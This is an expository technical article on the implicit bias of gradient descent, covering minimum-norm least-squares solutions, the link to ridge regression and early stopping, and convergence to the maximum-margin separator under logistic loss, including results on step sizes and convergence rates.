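# The implicit bias of gradient descent on separable and overparameterised models, and how training data can distort it

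## Why gradient descent prefers some solutions to others

Implicit bias (or implicit regularisation) is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though no penalty in the training objective favours them. It matters most for deep neural networks, which often have far more parameters than training examples. The data alone then do not determine what the network computes on other inputs, so the training procedure does.

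A model, in this sense, is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training starts from a set of examples, each an input paired with a label (the desired output), and from a training loss, a single number that measures how far the model's outputs fall from the labels. Gradient descent lowers that number step by step. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, so it points in the direction of steepest increase, and each step subtracts a small multiple of it:

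$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t).$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in common use, estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Theorists often prefer to study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth curve with velocity $-\nabla L(w)$.

An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly in many different ways, each called an interpolating solution. Such a solution may or may not generalise, meaning do well on new inputs from the same source. The traditional advice was to secure generalisation by keeping the model small or penalising complexity. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested that advice by training an image classifier with about 1.65 million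 parameters on the 50,000 training images of the ten-class CIFAR10 dataset. The network fitted the training set perfectly both with and without two standard aids, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights. It classified 89.05% of the test images correctly with both aids and 85.75% with neither, where guessing would give 10%, so most of its accuracy did not come from the aids.

### One equation in two unknowns

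The smallest example of implicit bias needs only one training example, with input $(1, 2)$ and label 1. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so it fits this example whenever

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1.$$

The solutions form a line that includes $(1, 0)$, $(0, \tfrac12)$ and $(-1, 1)$. All three have zero training loss, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them, but on the new input $(1, 0)$ they predict 1, 0 and −1.

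Take the squared loss $L(w) = \tfrac12(w_1 + 2w_2 - 1)^2$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = (w_1 + 2w_2 - 1)\,(1, 2),$$

the current error times the training input. Wherever the weights are, then, gradient descent can move them only forwards or backwards along the direction $(1, 2)$. From a start at $(0, 0)$ with step size 0.1, the first step leads to $(0.1, 0.2)$, the second to $(0.15, 0.3)$, the third to $(0.175, 0.35)$. The error halves each time and the weights approach $(\tfrac15, \tfrac25)$, the point where the line of solutions meets the line through the origin in the direction $(1, 2)$. The two lines cross at a right angle, so this is also the point of the solution line closest to the origin. Its Euclidean norm, the ordinary length $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$, is about 0.447, against 0.5 for $(0, \tfrac12)$ and 1 for $(1, 0)$.

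The argument carries over to any number of examples and weights. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, let $y$ hold the labels, and suppose that there are more weights than examples and that at least one exact fit exists. The loss $\tfrac12\|Xw - y\|^2$ has gradient $X^\top(Xw - y)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Starting from zero, gradient descent only ever adds up such sums, so the weights stay in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. Suppose the weights converge to an interpolating solution $\hat w$. Any other interpolating solution has the form $\hat w + z$ with $Xz = 0$, which means that $z$ is perpendicular to every training input and hence to $\hat w$. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

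$$\|\hat w + z\|^2 = \|\hat w\|^2 + \|z\|^2,$$

so every other solution is longer. Gradient descent from zero finds the interpolating solution of least Euclidean norm.

The proof assumes that training reaches a perfect fit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates this assumption from the conclusion because convergence is itself a hard problem in nonlinear models. For least squares, the assumption is easy to check because under gradient flow the error $r = Xw - y$ obeys $\dot r = -XX^\top r$ and decays exponentially.

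The solution gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From $(1, 1)$, the model at first predicts 3, and gradient descent moves back along $(1, 2)$ until it stops at $(\tfrac35, \tfrac15)$. The starting point $(2, -1)$ is perpendicular to the training input, so the model at first predicts 0 for the training example, and the training loss follows exactly the same course as from a start at zero. Yet the weights end at $(\tfrac{11}5, -\tfrac35)$, and the prediction on the new input $(1, 0)$ is 2.2, compared with 0.2 from the start at zero. Training never removes the component along $(2, -1)$ because every update is along $(1, 2)$. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, gradient descent on such a problem converges to the interpolating solution closest to where it started.

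### What the bias depends on

For linear regression, Gunasekar and colleagues point out that neither the step size nor the use of small batches changes this result, as long as training converges to a perfect fit. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, does not change it either if the weights start at zero. The result holds in each case because the updates stay within the span of the inputs.

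Other optimisers leave the span. At each step, coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope. In the example, the slope for $w_2$ is always twice the slope for $w_1$, so coordinate descent starting from zero changes only $w_2$ and ends at $(0, \tfrac12)$.

Rewriting the model can have the same effect without changing the optimiser. Following Zhao, write each weight as a square, $w_i = u_i^2$, and run gradient flow on the $u_i$. By the chain rule, each $w_i$ changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so small weights grow slowly. In the example, the logarithm of $w_2$ rises twice as fast as that of $w_1$. If both weights start at 0.0001, training ends near $(0.007, 0.496)$, and as the starting value shrinks towards zero, the endpoint approaches $(0, \tfrac12)$. This solution has the smallest sum of weights among the non-negative ones, whereas the original model led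 to the smallest sum of squares. The predictions available on the solution line are the same for both models, and only the coordinates in which gradient descent takes its steps differ.

The solution gradient descent prefers also depends on the loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied the logistic loss, which no finite weights can bring to zero, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They found that the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the separating boundary with the largest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

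Finally, the bias depends on the data. In linear regression the data fix the span, so every added example can change the solution. With nonlinear models, the data can also determine whether the minimum-norm rule holds. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a shallow model built on the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Earlier work had found that the minimum-norm rule holds exactly for mutually perpendicular training inputs, and that no such rule exists for the worst datasets. The paper proves an intermediate result for random inputs of sufficiently high dimension, where the limit of gradient descent is close to the minimum-norm solution with high probability. The gap is of order $\sqrt{n/\Lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\Lambda$ is the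 total variance of the inputs over all directions.

The phrase "the implicit bias of gradient descent" is imprecise because the bias depends on the combination of optimiser, model, loss, starting point and data. A theorem about one combination may not hold for similar ones.

### Penalties and early stopping

Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss. In ridge regression the term is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, with a positive number $\lambda$ that sets its strength. For the one-example problem the minimiser works out as

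$$w_\lambda = \frac{1}{5 + \lambda}\,(1, 2).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is $(\tfrac16, \tfrac13)$, which predicts $\tfrac56$ for the training example. Ridge regression gives up some fit to get a smaller norm. It also has a single minimiser, so the starting point doesn't affect the solution. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, $w_\lambda$ tends to $(\tfrac15, \tfrac25)$, the solution that unpenalised gradient descent finds from zero. Zhao proves the same agreement for every least-squares problem with an exact fit. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) reserve "regularisation" for methods that sacrifice fit, and speak of an implicit inductive bias when an algorithm only chooses among perfect fits.

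Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, so it belongs with the methods that sacrifice fit, although many authors call it implicit regularisation because it adds no penalty. After two steps of the run above, the weights $(0.15, 0.3)$ predict 0.75 for the training example and equal the ridge solution for $\lambda = \tfrac53$. With several examples, early stopping and ridge regression no longer match exactly. Along a direction in which the data have strength $s$, ridge regression keeps the fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the full fit, while gradient flow at time $t$ keeps $1 - e^{-st}$.

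Early-stopped gradient descent and ridge regression often have similar prediction error. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved that the error of gradient flow with the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge regression with the best penalty. This comparison averages over true weights spread evenly in all directions, the case that suits ridge regression best. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) also treats a setting where ridge regression is optimal, and finds that ridge regression with the right penalty can come close to the best achievable error, but gradient descent cannot, even with the best stopping time. Across linear problems as a whole, gradient descent compares better. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows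 that, under standard assumptions on the inputs and the noise, suitably stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor. On some problems, even the best-tuned ridge regression is worse than gradient descent by a power of the sample size.

### Singular values, rank and nuclear norm

When the unknown is a matrix, its size and its simplicity can come apart. Take the matrix

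$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & m \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that the data reveal every entry except $m$. Filling in such gaps is the problem of matrix completion. A matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes. With $m = 4$ the matrix stretches the direction $(1, 2)$ by a factor of 5 and sends the perpendicular direction $(2, -1)$ to zero, so the singular values are 5 and 0. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero, here one. A rank of one means that each row is a multiple of the same row. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 5. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean norm of the entries, the square root of the sum of their squares.

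| Missing entry $m$ | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 and 1.56 | 2 | 4.12 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Each row shows the best completion by one of the three standards. Setting the missing entry to 0 minimises the Frobenius norm, 1 minimises the nuclear norm, and 4 minimises the rank. Gradient descent on the entries themselves, started at zero, leaves the missing entry at 0 because the loss does not depend on it. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proves this least-Frobenius-norm result as a warm-up before turning to gradient descent on the factors of a matrix, which tends towards low rank instead.

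The nuclear norm is often minimised in place of rank because it is convex and therefore much easier to minimise. Under suitable conditions on the measurements, its minimiser is the desired low-rank matrix. The table shows that without such conditions, minimising the nuclear norm and minimising rank can give different matrices.

### Why simplicity helps, and why it may not

A linear model with a small norm changes its output slowly, since its predictions for two inputs a distance $\delta$ apart differ by at most $\|w\|\delta$. A large margin gives similar protection in classification, because a new input falls on the correct side of the boundary if its distance from a training example of its own class is less than the margin. Low rank helps because it leaves less to learn. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but one of rank 2 has only 396 degrees of freedom, so a modest number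 of well-placed observations may determine it.

All of this helps only if the truth is simple in the same sense. Suppose that in the two-weight example the true rule is $(1, 0)$: the label equals the first feature. The training label 1 is then correct, and the minimum-norm solution still predicts 0.2 for the input $(1, 0)$, whose true label is 1. With many weights the loss can be nearly total. In a standard model that Zhao presents, the inputs vary equally in all directions and there are $\gamma > 1$ times as many weights as examples. For large samples the excess error of the minimum-norm solution approaches

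$$r^2\left(1 - \frac1\gamma\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma - 1},$$

where $r$ is the norm of the true weights and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the labels. A model that always predicts zero has excess error $r^2$. With ten weights per example and no noise at all, the minimum-norm solution therefore removes only a tenth of that error, since the examples span only a tenth of the directions in which the true weights may point.

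The norm also depends on the units of measurement. If the second feature in the small example is recorded in units ten times smaller, the same training input becomes $(1, 20)$, and the minimum-norm prediction for $(1, 0)$ falls from 0.2 to about 0.0025. Zhang and colleagues encountered a similar problem in practice with handwritten digits. A minimum-norm fit to the raw images had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%, so choosing the classifier with the smaller norm would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

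Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude more generally from such cases that the theorems in classical learning theory connecting simplicity with generalisation concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, measured by how many patterns of labels the class can fit. They know of no comparable theorem that starts from the low norm of a single model. Bounds that mention the norm of a trained model use it to define such a class, and for interpolating models they are typically too loose to be informative. In linear regression, gradient descent provably finds the minimum-norm solution, but showing that this solution predicts well requires a further assumption about the data.

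## Separable data and the maximum margin

Classifiers are usually trained with the logistic loss, which, unlike the squared loss, cannot reach zero at finite weights. When the classes are separable, the weights therefore keep growing, and the implicit bias is in the direction they grow.

A linear classifier with weights $w$ labels each input $x$ as +1 or −1 according to the sign of $w \cdot x$. To simplify the notation, we multiply every input by its label, so a negative example at $(0, -1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The classifier is then right on example $n$ exactly when $w \cdot x_n > 0$, and the data are linearly separable when a single $w$ achieves this for all examples. Training data are nearly always separable for overparameterised linear models. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that, with far more dimensions than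 examples, the minimum-norm exact fit to the labels exists with high probability and separates the data.

### A loss with no minimum

The logistic loss is

$$L(w) = \sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot x_n}\right).$$

Every term of the loss is positive and shrinks as $w \cdot x_n$ grows. If $w$ separates the data, scaling it up brings the loss ever closer to zero without reaching it, so no finite $w$ is a minimiser. Soudry and colleagues show that the gradient does not vanish at any finite point either. For any separator $w_*$, $w_* \cdot \nabla L(w)$ is a sum of negative terms, so it cannot be zero. But gradient descent with small enough steps drives the gradient of a smooth loss to zero, and here that can happen only if every $w \cdot x_n$ goes to infinity.

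Lengthening $w$ does not change the sign of any prediction, so only the direction $w/\|w\|$ matters for classification. Along every separating direction, the loss tends to zero as $\|w\|$ grows. Gradient descent nevertheless keeps changing the direction of $w$ after it first separates the data.

An example that can be solved exactly shows the turning. Take the folded points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the exponential loss $e^{-u}$, which behaves like the logistic loss when $u$ is large. The total loss is $e^{-2w_1} + e^{-w_2}$, and any direction with two positive weights separates the data. Gradient flow obeys

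$$\dot w_1 = 2e^{-2w_1}, \qquad \dot w_2 = e^{-w_2},$$

and from a start at zero the solution is

$$w_1 = \tfrac12\log(1 + 4t), \qquad w_2 = \log(1 + t).$$

At first the two points have equal weight in the gradient, so $w$ moves in the direction of their sum, $(2, 1)$. For large $t$ the ratio $w_1/w_2$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \log 2/\log t$, which tends to one half.

| Time $t$ | Loss | $w_1/w_2$ | Margin | Angle to the limit direction |
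|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.791 | 11.2° |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.60 | 0.857 | 4.4° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000125 | 0.55 | 0.876 | 2.3° |
| 10³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.51 | 0.891 | 0.5° |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.894 | 0° |

The limit direction $(1, 2)$ has the largest margin. For a separating $w$, the margin is the smallest value of $w \cdot x_n / \|w\|$ over the data points. Here it is largest when $2w_1 = w_2$, which makes both points equally far from the boundary.

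### The max-margin theorem

To state the result in general, define

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

This is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a classical method that finds the separating hyperplane with the largest margin. Minimising the norm maximises the margin because a unit vector with margin $m$ must be scaled by $1/m$ to satisfy the constraints. The shortest vector that satisfies them therefore points in the direction with the largest margin, $\gamma = 1/\|\hat w\|$. In the example, $\hat w = (\tfrac12, 1)$.

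Soudry and colleagues proved that on every linearly separable dataset, and from every starting point, gradient descent satisfies

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where the residual $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\log\log t$ and stays bounded for almost all datasets. Dividing by the norm gives $w(t)/\|w(t)\| \to \hat w/\|\hat w\|$.

The theorem has three conditions besides separability:

- The loss $\ell(u)$ is positive, decreases to zero, and is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most some constant $\beta$. It need not be convex.
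- The slope has a tight exponential tail. For large $u$, $-\ell'(u)$ lies between $(1 - e^{-\mu u})e^{-u}$ and $(1 + e^{-\mu u})e^{-u}$ for some $\mu > 0$, after a suitable choice of units.
- The step size satisfies $\eta < 2/(\beta\sigma_{\max}^2)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of inputs.

The logistic loss meets the first two conditions with $\beta = \tfrac14$. The exponential loss has no global $\beta$, but the theorem still covers it if the step size $\eta$ is less than the reciprocal of the initial loss.

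Unlike in least squares, the starting point does not affect the limiting direction of $w$. Training still leaves the component of $w$ perpendicular to the inputs unchanged, but the rest of $w$ grows without bound, so the perpendicular component's contribution to the direction shrinks to zero.

The theorem extends to several classes under the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class version of the logistic loss. For almost all separable datasets, the weight vectors of the classes grow along the solution of a multi-class SVM, in which the score of the correct class must exceed every other score by at least 1. An explicit penalty can also produce the max-margin direction. Rosset and colleagues had shown in 2004 that the direction of the minimiser of a logistic-type loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$ approaches it as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

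### Why the nearest points take over

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with the exponential loss, for which

$$-\nabla L(w) = \sum_n e^{-w \cdot x_n}\, x_n.$$

Suppose the direction of $w$ converges, so that $w(t) = g(t)\,w_\infty + \rho(t)$ with $g(t) \to \infty$ and $\rho(t)$ much smaller than $g(t)$. The coefficient of $x_n$ in the gradient is then roughly $e^{-g(t)\,w_\infty \cdot x_n}$. When $g = 10$, a point with $w_\infty \cdot x_n = 1$ has a coefficient about 22,000 times larger than a point farther from the boundary with $w_\infty \cdot x_n = 2$, and this ratio keeps growing with $g$. In the long run, only the points nearest to the boundary, the support vectors, contribute to the updates.

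The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all updates. Since their norm goes to infinity, the start and the early updates make up a vanishing share, so $w_\infty$ must itself be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescale it so that the support vectors satisfy $w \cdot x_n = 1$, and call the result $\hat w$. It has the form

$$\hat w = \sum_n \alpha_n x_n, \qquad \alpha_n \ge 0,$$

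and for every $n$ either $\hat w \cdot x_n = 1$, or $\hat w \cdot x_n > 1$ and $\alpha_n = 0$. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the SVM problem, the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints.

Because the SVM problem is convex, a point that meets them is the optimum. To check this directly, take any $w$ with $w \cdot x_n \ge 1$ for all $n$. Then

$$w \cdot \hat w = \sum_n \alpha_n\, w \cdot x_n \;\ge\; \sum_n \alpha_n = \sum_n \alpha_n\, \hat w \cdot x_n = \|\hat w\|^2,$$

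and since $w \cdot \hat w \le \|w\|\|\hat w\|$, it follows that $\|w\| \ge \|\hat w\|$.

The factor $\log t$ makes the velocity of the weights match the negative gradient. If $w = \hat w\log t + \rho$ with $\rho$ nearly constant, the weights move at velocity $\hat w/t = \sum_n (\alpha_n/t)\,x_n$. The support vectors contribute $\sum_n (1/t)\,e^{-\rho \cdot x_n} x_n$ to the negative gradient. The two agree when $e^{-\rho \cdot x_n} = \alpha_n$, which also determines the residual $\rho$. In the example, $\hat w = \tfrac14(2, 0) + 1\cdot(0, 1)$, so $e^{-2\rho_1} = \tfrac14$ and $e^{-\rho_2} = 1$. The residual is therefore $(\log 2, 0)$, which matches the exact solution.

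If we add a third point at $(3, 3)$, its value of $\hat w \cdot x$ is 4.5, so its coefficient in the gradient falls like $t^{-4.5}$. Its contributions over training sum to a finite vector, which shifts the residual but not the limiting direction.

The argument so far assumes that the direction has a limit. The full proof substitutes $\hat w\log t + \rho(t)$ into the gradient descent update. Outside certain degenerate cases, $\|\rho\|$ then grows at step $t$ by at most a constant times $t^{-\nu}$, with $\nu > 1$. These increments have a finite sum, so $\rho$ stays bounded.

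Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, found a different route that does not assume a limit. For gradient flow on the exponential loss it takes only a few lines. Let $R$ be the average loss over the $n$ examples, so that $R = 1$ at $w = 0$, and let $\bar u$ be the unit vector in the max-margin direction. Every $\bar u \cdot x_i$ is at least $\gamma$, so

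$$\|\nabla R\| \ge -\bar u \cdot \nabla R = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-w \cdot x_i}\,\bar u \cdot x_i \ge \gamma R.$$

For each unit of distance that the weights travel, $\log R$ therefore falls by at least $\gamma$. The distance travelled from zero is at least $\|w\|$, which gives $\log R \le -\gamma\|w\|$. The example with the smallest $w \cdot x_i$ alone contributes $\tfrac1n e^{-\min_i w \cdot x_i}$ to $R$. Combining the two facts and dividing by $\|w\|$,

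$$\frac{\min_i w \cdot x_i}{\|w\|} \ge \gamma - \frac{\log n}{\|w\|}.$$

The margin is therefore within $\log n/\|w\|$ of its maximum throughout training. In the worked example at $t = 1{,}000$, the norm is 8.06, so the gap is at most 0.086; the actual gap is 0.037. Most of the work in the paper is handling discrete steps and the logistic loss, which resembles the exponential loss only once every example's loss is small.

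### How fast the direction converges

The loss falls as $1/t$, but the direction of $w(t)$ and its margin converge at logarithmic rates. Soudry and colleagues bound the distance between $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ and its limit by a constant times $1/\log t$ for almost every dataset, and by a constant times $\log\log t/\log t$ for the rest. The gap between the current margin and the maximum is of order $1/\log t$ for every separable dataset. They also construct data on which these rates are tight, apart from the $\log\log t$ factor.

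The error shrinks as $1/\log t$, so squaring the training time halves it. In the table above, for example, the angle drops from 4.4° to 2.3° between $t = 1{,}000$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, while the loss falls a thousandfold. The ratio $w_1/w_2$ reaches 0.51 only at $t = 2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$.

### Training past zero error

The margin keeps growing after the training loss has become tiny, so the classifier can still be changing when the loss looks flat. Soudry and colleagues give this as a reason why continued training can help after the training error has reached zero.

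The same growth of the weights can make the validation loss misleading. Suppose the max-margin separator misclassifies one validation example, with $\hat w \cdot x = -c$. Since $w(t) \approx \hat w\log t$, the logistic loss on that example is about $c\log t$ and rises without limit. The validation loss then grows even if the number of mistakes falls. Soudry and colleagues conclude that the validation error is the better guide to when to stop training. That advice suits uses where only the predicted class matters. If the predicted probabilities are also used, the rising loss reflects a real fault, because the model assigns ever higher probabilities to its wrong predictions.

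They observed the pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a model outside the theorem's scope. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came by epoch 400, when the validation error was 9.1% and 0.07% of the training examples were still misclassified. At epoch 2,000 the training error was zero. The validation error was then 8.92%, and another 2,000 epochs lowered it by only 0.02 percentage points. The experiment clearly shows that validation loss can rise while validation error falls, but it gives little evidence that training beyond zero training error makes a useful difference.

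### The tail of the loss

The proof needs the exponential tail because, as the weights grow, it makes the gradient coefficients of the nearest points much larger than all others. This does not happen with a heavier tail. If the loss falls like $1/u$ for large $u$, its slope is $-1/u^2$, so a point with twice the output of another has a quarter of its coefficient in the gradient. That ratio stays the same however large the weights become, so the contribution of the farther point never becomes negligible.

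In the worked example, gradient flow with this tail gives $\dot w_1 = 2/(2w_1)^2$ and $\dot w_2 = 1/w_2^2$. Both weights grow as the cube root of $t$, and $w_1/w_2$ tends to $2^{-1/3} \approx 0.79$ instead of 0.5. The margin tends to 0.78, below the maximum of 0.894, although the loss goes to zero and every training point is classified correctly.

Soudry and colleagues report a general result by Nacson and co-workers that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the max-margin separator. Nacson and co-workers also found that, among losses whose slopes fall like $e^{-u^\nu}$ with $\nu > \tfrac14$, the plain exponential, $\nu = 1$, converges fastest. If the steps are small, the shape of the loss away from the tail does not affect the limit, so the logistic and exponential losses lead to the same separator even though they treat misclassified points very differently.

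### Degenerate data and the intercept

The exceptional datasets with a slower rate contain a point that lies exactly on the margin but has coefficient $\alpha_n = 0$ because the solution does not need it. For example, the folded points $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ have the SVM solution $\hat w = (0, 1)$, which the first point alone determines. The second point also satisfies $\hat w \cdot x = 1$, so it keeps contributing to the gradient and pushing $w_1$ upwards.

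Under the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero follows the curve

$$w_2 = w_1 + e^{w_1} - 1.$$

So $w_2$ grows like $\log t$, while $w_1$ grows like $\log\log t$. The direction still converges to $(0, 1)$, but slowly. After roughly a million units of time, $w_2$ has reached 14, $w_1$ is about 2.5, and the angle is still 10°. Moving the second point to $(1, 1.1)$ takes it off the margin, and $w_1$ stays bounded. Moving it to $(1, 0.9)$ makes it necessary to the solution, which changes to $(0.1, 1)$. Data drawn from a continuous distribution are degenerate with probability zero.

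A more common complication is the intercept. The theorem treats boundaries through the origin, whereas practical classifiers usually predict the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Adding a constant feature equal to 1 makes the theorem apply, but the solution then minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, while the usual SVM minimises $\|w\|^2$ alone, so the boundaries can differ. On a line with one positive example at 1 and one negative example at −5, the usual SVM puts the boundary halfway between them, at −2. Gradient descent with the constant feature converges in direction to $w = b = \tfrac12$, which puts the boundary at −1, 2 units from the positive example instead of 3.

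### Data that no hyperplane separates

Ji and Telgarsky also worked out what happens when the data are not separable, or only partly so. Their construction splits the dataset in two. An example belongs to the separable part if some vector $u$ classifies it correctly and puts no other example on the wrong side, though it may leave others exactly on the boundary. In the remaining part, any vector that is right about one example is wrong about another. On the space spanned by these conflicting examples, the loss has a unique finite minimiser $\bar v$. Perpendicular to that space, the separable part has a max-margin direction $\bar u$. Gradient descent follows the ray

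$$\bar v + r\,\bar u, \qquad r \to \infty.$$

Suppose the input $(0, 1)$ appears three times in the training set, twice with a positive label and once with a negative one, and a fourth example, also positive, lies at $(1, 3)$. The three copies have conflicting labels and span the vertical axis. The logistic loss on them is smallest at $w_2 = \log 2$, where the model assigns the positive label a probability of two thirds, its observed frequency among the copies. The fourth example is separable, and its component perpendicular to the vertical axis points along $(1, 0)$. So $w_1$ grows like $\log t$ while $w_2$ converges to $\log 2$.

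If the separable part is empty, the loss has a unique finite minimiser, so the implicit bias disappears. If the conflicting part is empty, the result reduces to the max-margin theorem. With step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, Ji and Telgarsky bound the squared error by order $(\log t)^2/\sqrt t$ in the finite part and by order $\log\log t/\log t$ in the direction, so the finite part converges much faster.

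### Large step sizes

The condition $\eta < 2/(\beta\sigma_{\max}^2)$ guarantees that the loss falls at every step. People often train neural networks with steps large enough that the loss goes up and down while declining over longer periods, a regime known as the edge of stability. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that the max-margin result for the logistic loss also holds in this regime. With any constant step size, the loss still falls as $1/t$ and the direction converges at rate $1/\log t$. Their proof assumes that the support vectors span the data and all have positive coefficients $\alpha_n$, and the constants in the bounds can grow exponentially with $\eta/\gamma$.

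They explain the mechanism with the folded points $(\gamma, 1)$ and $(\gamma, -1)$, whose max-margin direction is $(1, 0)$. The two points push the second weight in opposite directions, and a large step makes it overshoot from one side of zero to the other. But the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the overshoot is at most $\eta$. As the first weight grows, the gradient on both points shrinks like $1/t$. For the second weight, this has the same effect as a step size that decays like $1/t$, so the oscillation dies out.

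Unlike the logistic loss, the exponential loss has no limit on its slope. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $\eta = 4$ and a start at $(0, 1)$, the second weight goes from 1 to −0.85 and then to 0.74 under the logistic loss, but from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 10,900 under the exponential loss. Wu and colleagues prove that in such cases the exponential loss diverges and the second weight changes sign at every step, so the direction of the weights never converges. The two losses are therefore equivalent only for small steps. The logistic result also depends on separability. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) notes in its review of the field that large constant steps can make gradient descent cycle for ever on non-separable data.

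Large steps can also speed up training if the oscillation ends soon enough. Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu showed in 2024 that it ends within a number of steps proportional to the step size $\eta$, and that $t$ steps later the loss is of order $1/(\eta t)$, up to logarithmic factors. A run of $T$ steps can therefore set $\eta$ proportional to $T$ and finish with a loss of order $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$. In 2026, Crawshaw and Liu proved that for two-dimensional data the oscillation does not last longer as $\eta$ grows, once $\eta$ is large, and conjectured the same for every dimension.

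Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved the conjecture. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions with a sufficiently small margin, the longest possible oscillating phase grows as

$$(\log \eta)^{\min(n-2,\; d-2)}.$$

An example that contributes almost nothing to the gradient can become important again, because updates driven by other examples may slowly reduce its $w \cdot x_n$. In the worst case this recurs about $\log\eta$ times, and each additional interacting example multiplies the length of the phase by another factor of $\log\eta$.

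This growth is slow enough to allow very large steps. With $k = \min(n-2, d-2)$ and a step size of $e^{aT^{1/k}}$ for a small constant $a$, Wen and colleagues guarantee a final loss of at most $\tfrac{C}{T}e^{-aT^{1/k}}$. For three examples in three dimensions, $k = 1$ and the loss is exponentially small in $T$. For datasets of ordinary size, the improvement is only theoretical. With $k = 100$ and a million steps, $T^{1/k}$ is about 1.15, so the exponential factor barely changes the bound and the older $1/T^2$ bound is stronger.

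Gradually increasing the step size avoids the oscillation. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a simple schedule of growing steps, fixed in advance, makes the loss fall exponentially without entering the unstable regime. Growing steps can also speed up convergence to the maximum-margin direction. In Ji and Telgarsky's argument, the margin gap depends on the norm of the weights rather than directly on time, and under constant steps the norm grows only like $\log t$. Nacson and co-workers improved the margin's convergence rate from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt t$ by dividing the gradient of the exponential loss by its norm.

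### What holds at realistic training times

Training runs are far shorter than $10^{30}$ steps, so the theorem's practical value depends on how close the weights come to the max-margin direction early on. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studies gradient descent with small steps and measures the error as one minus the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\hat w$. For inputs of length at most 1, Bao proves that the error early in training is at most a constant minus a multiple of $\log\log t$, and gives a lower bound of the same form, so only the constants could be improved.

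The guarantee covers only rough alignment, because it stops applying once the cosine reaches about $\gamma$, or $\sqrt\gamma$ for the most favourable datasets. At a margin of 0.1, these values correspond to angles of 84° and 72°, not far from a right angle. The constants are also very large. For a margin of 0.5 and a start near zero, Bao's formula gives a time of more than $10^{36}$ as sufficient to reduce the error by 0.3.

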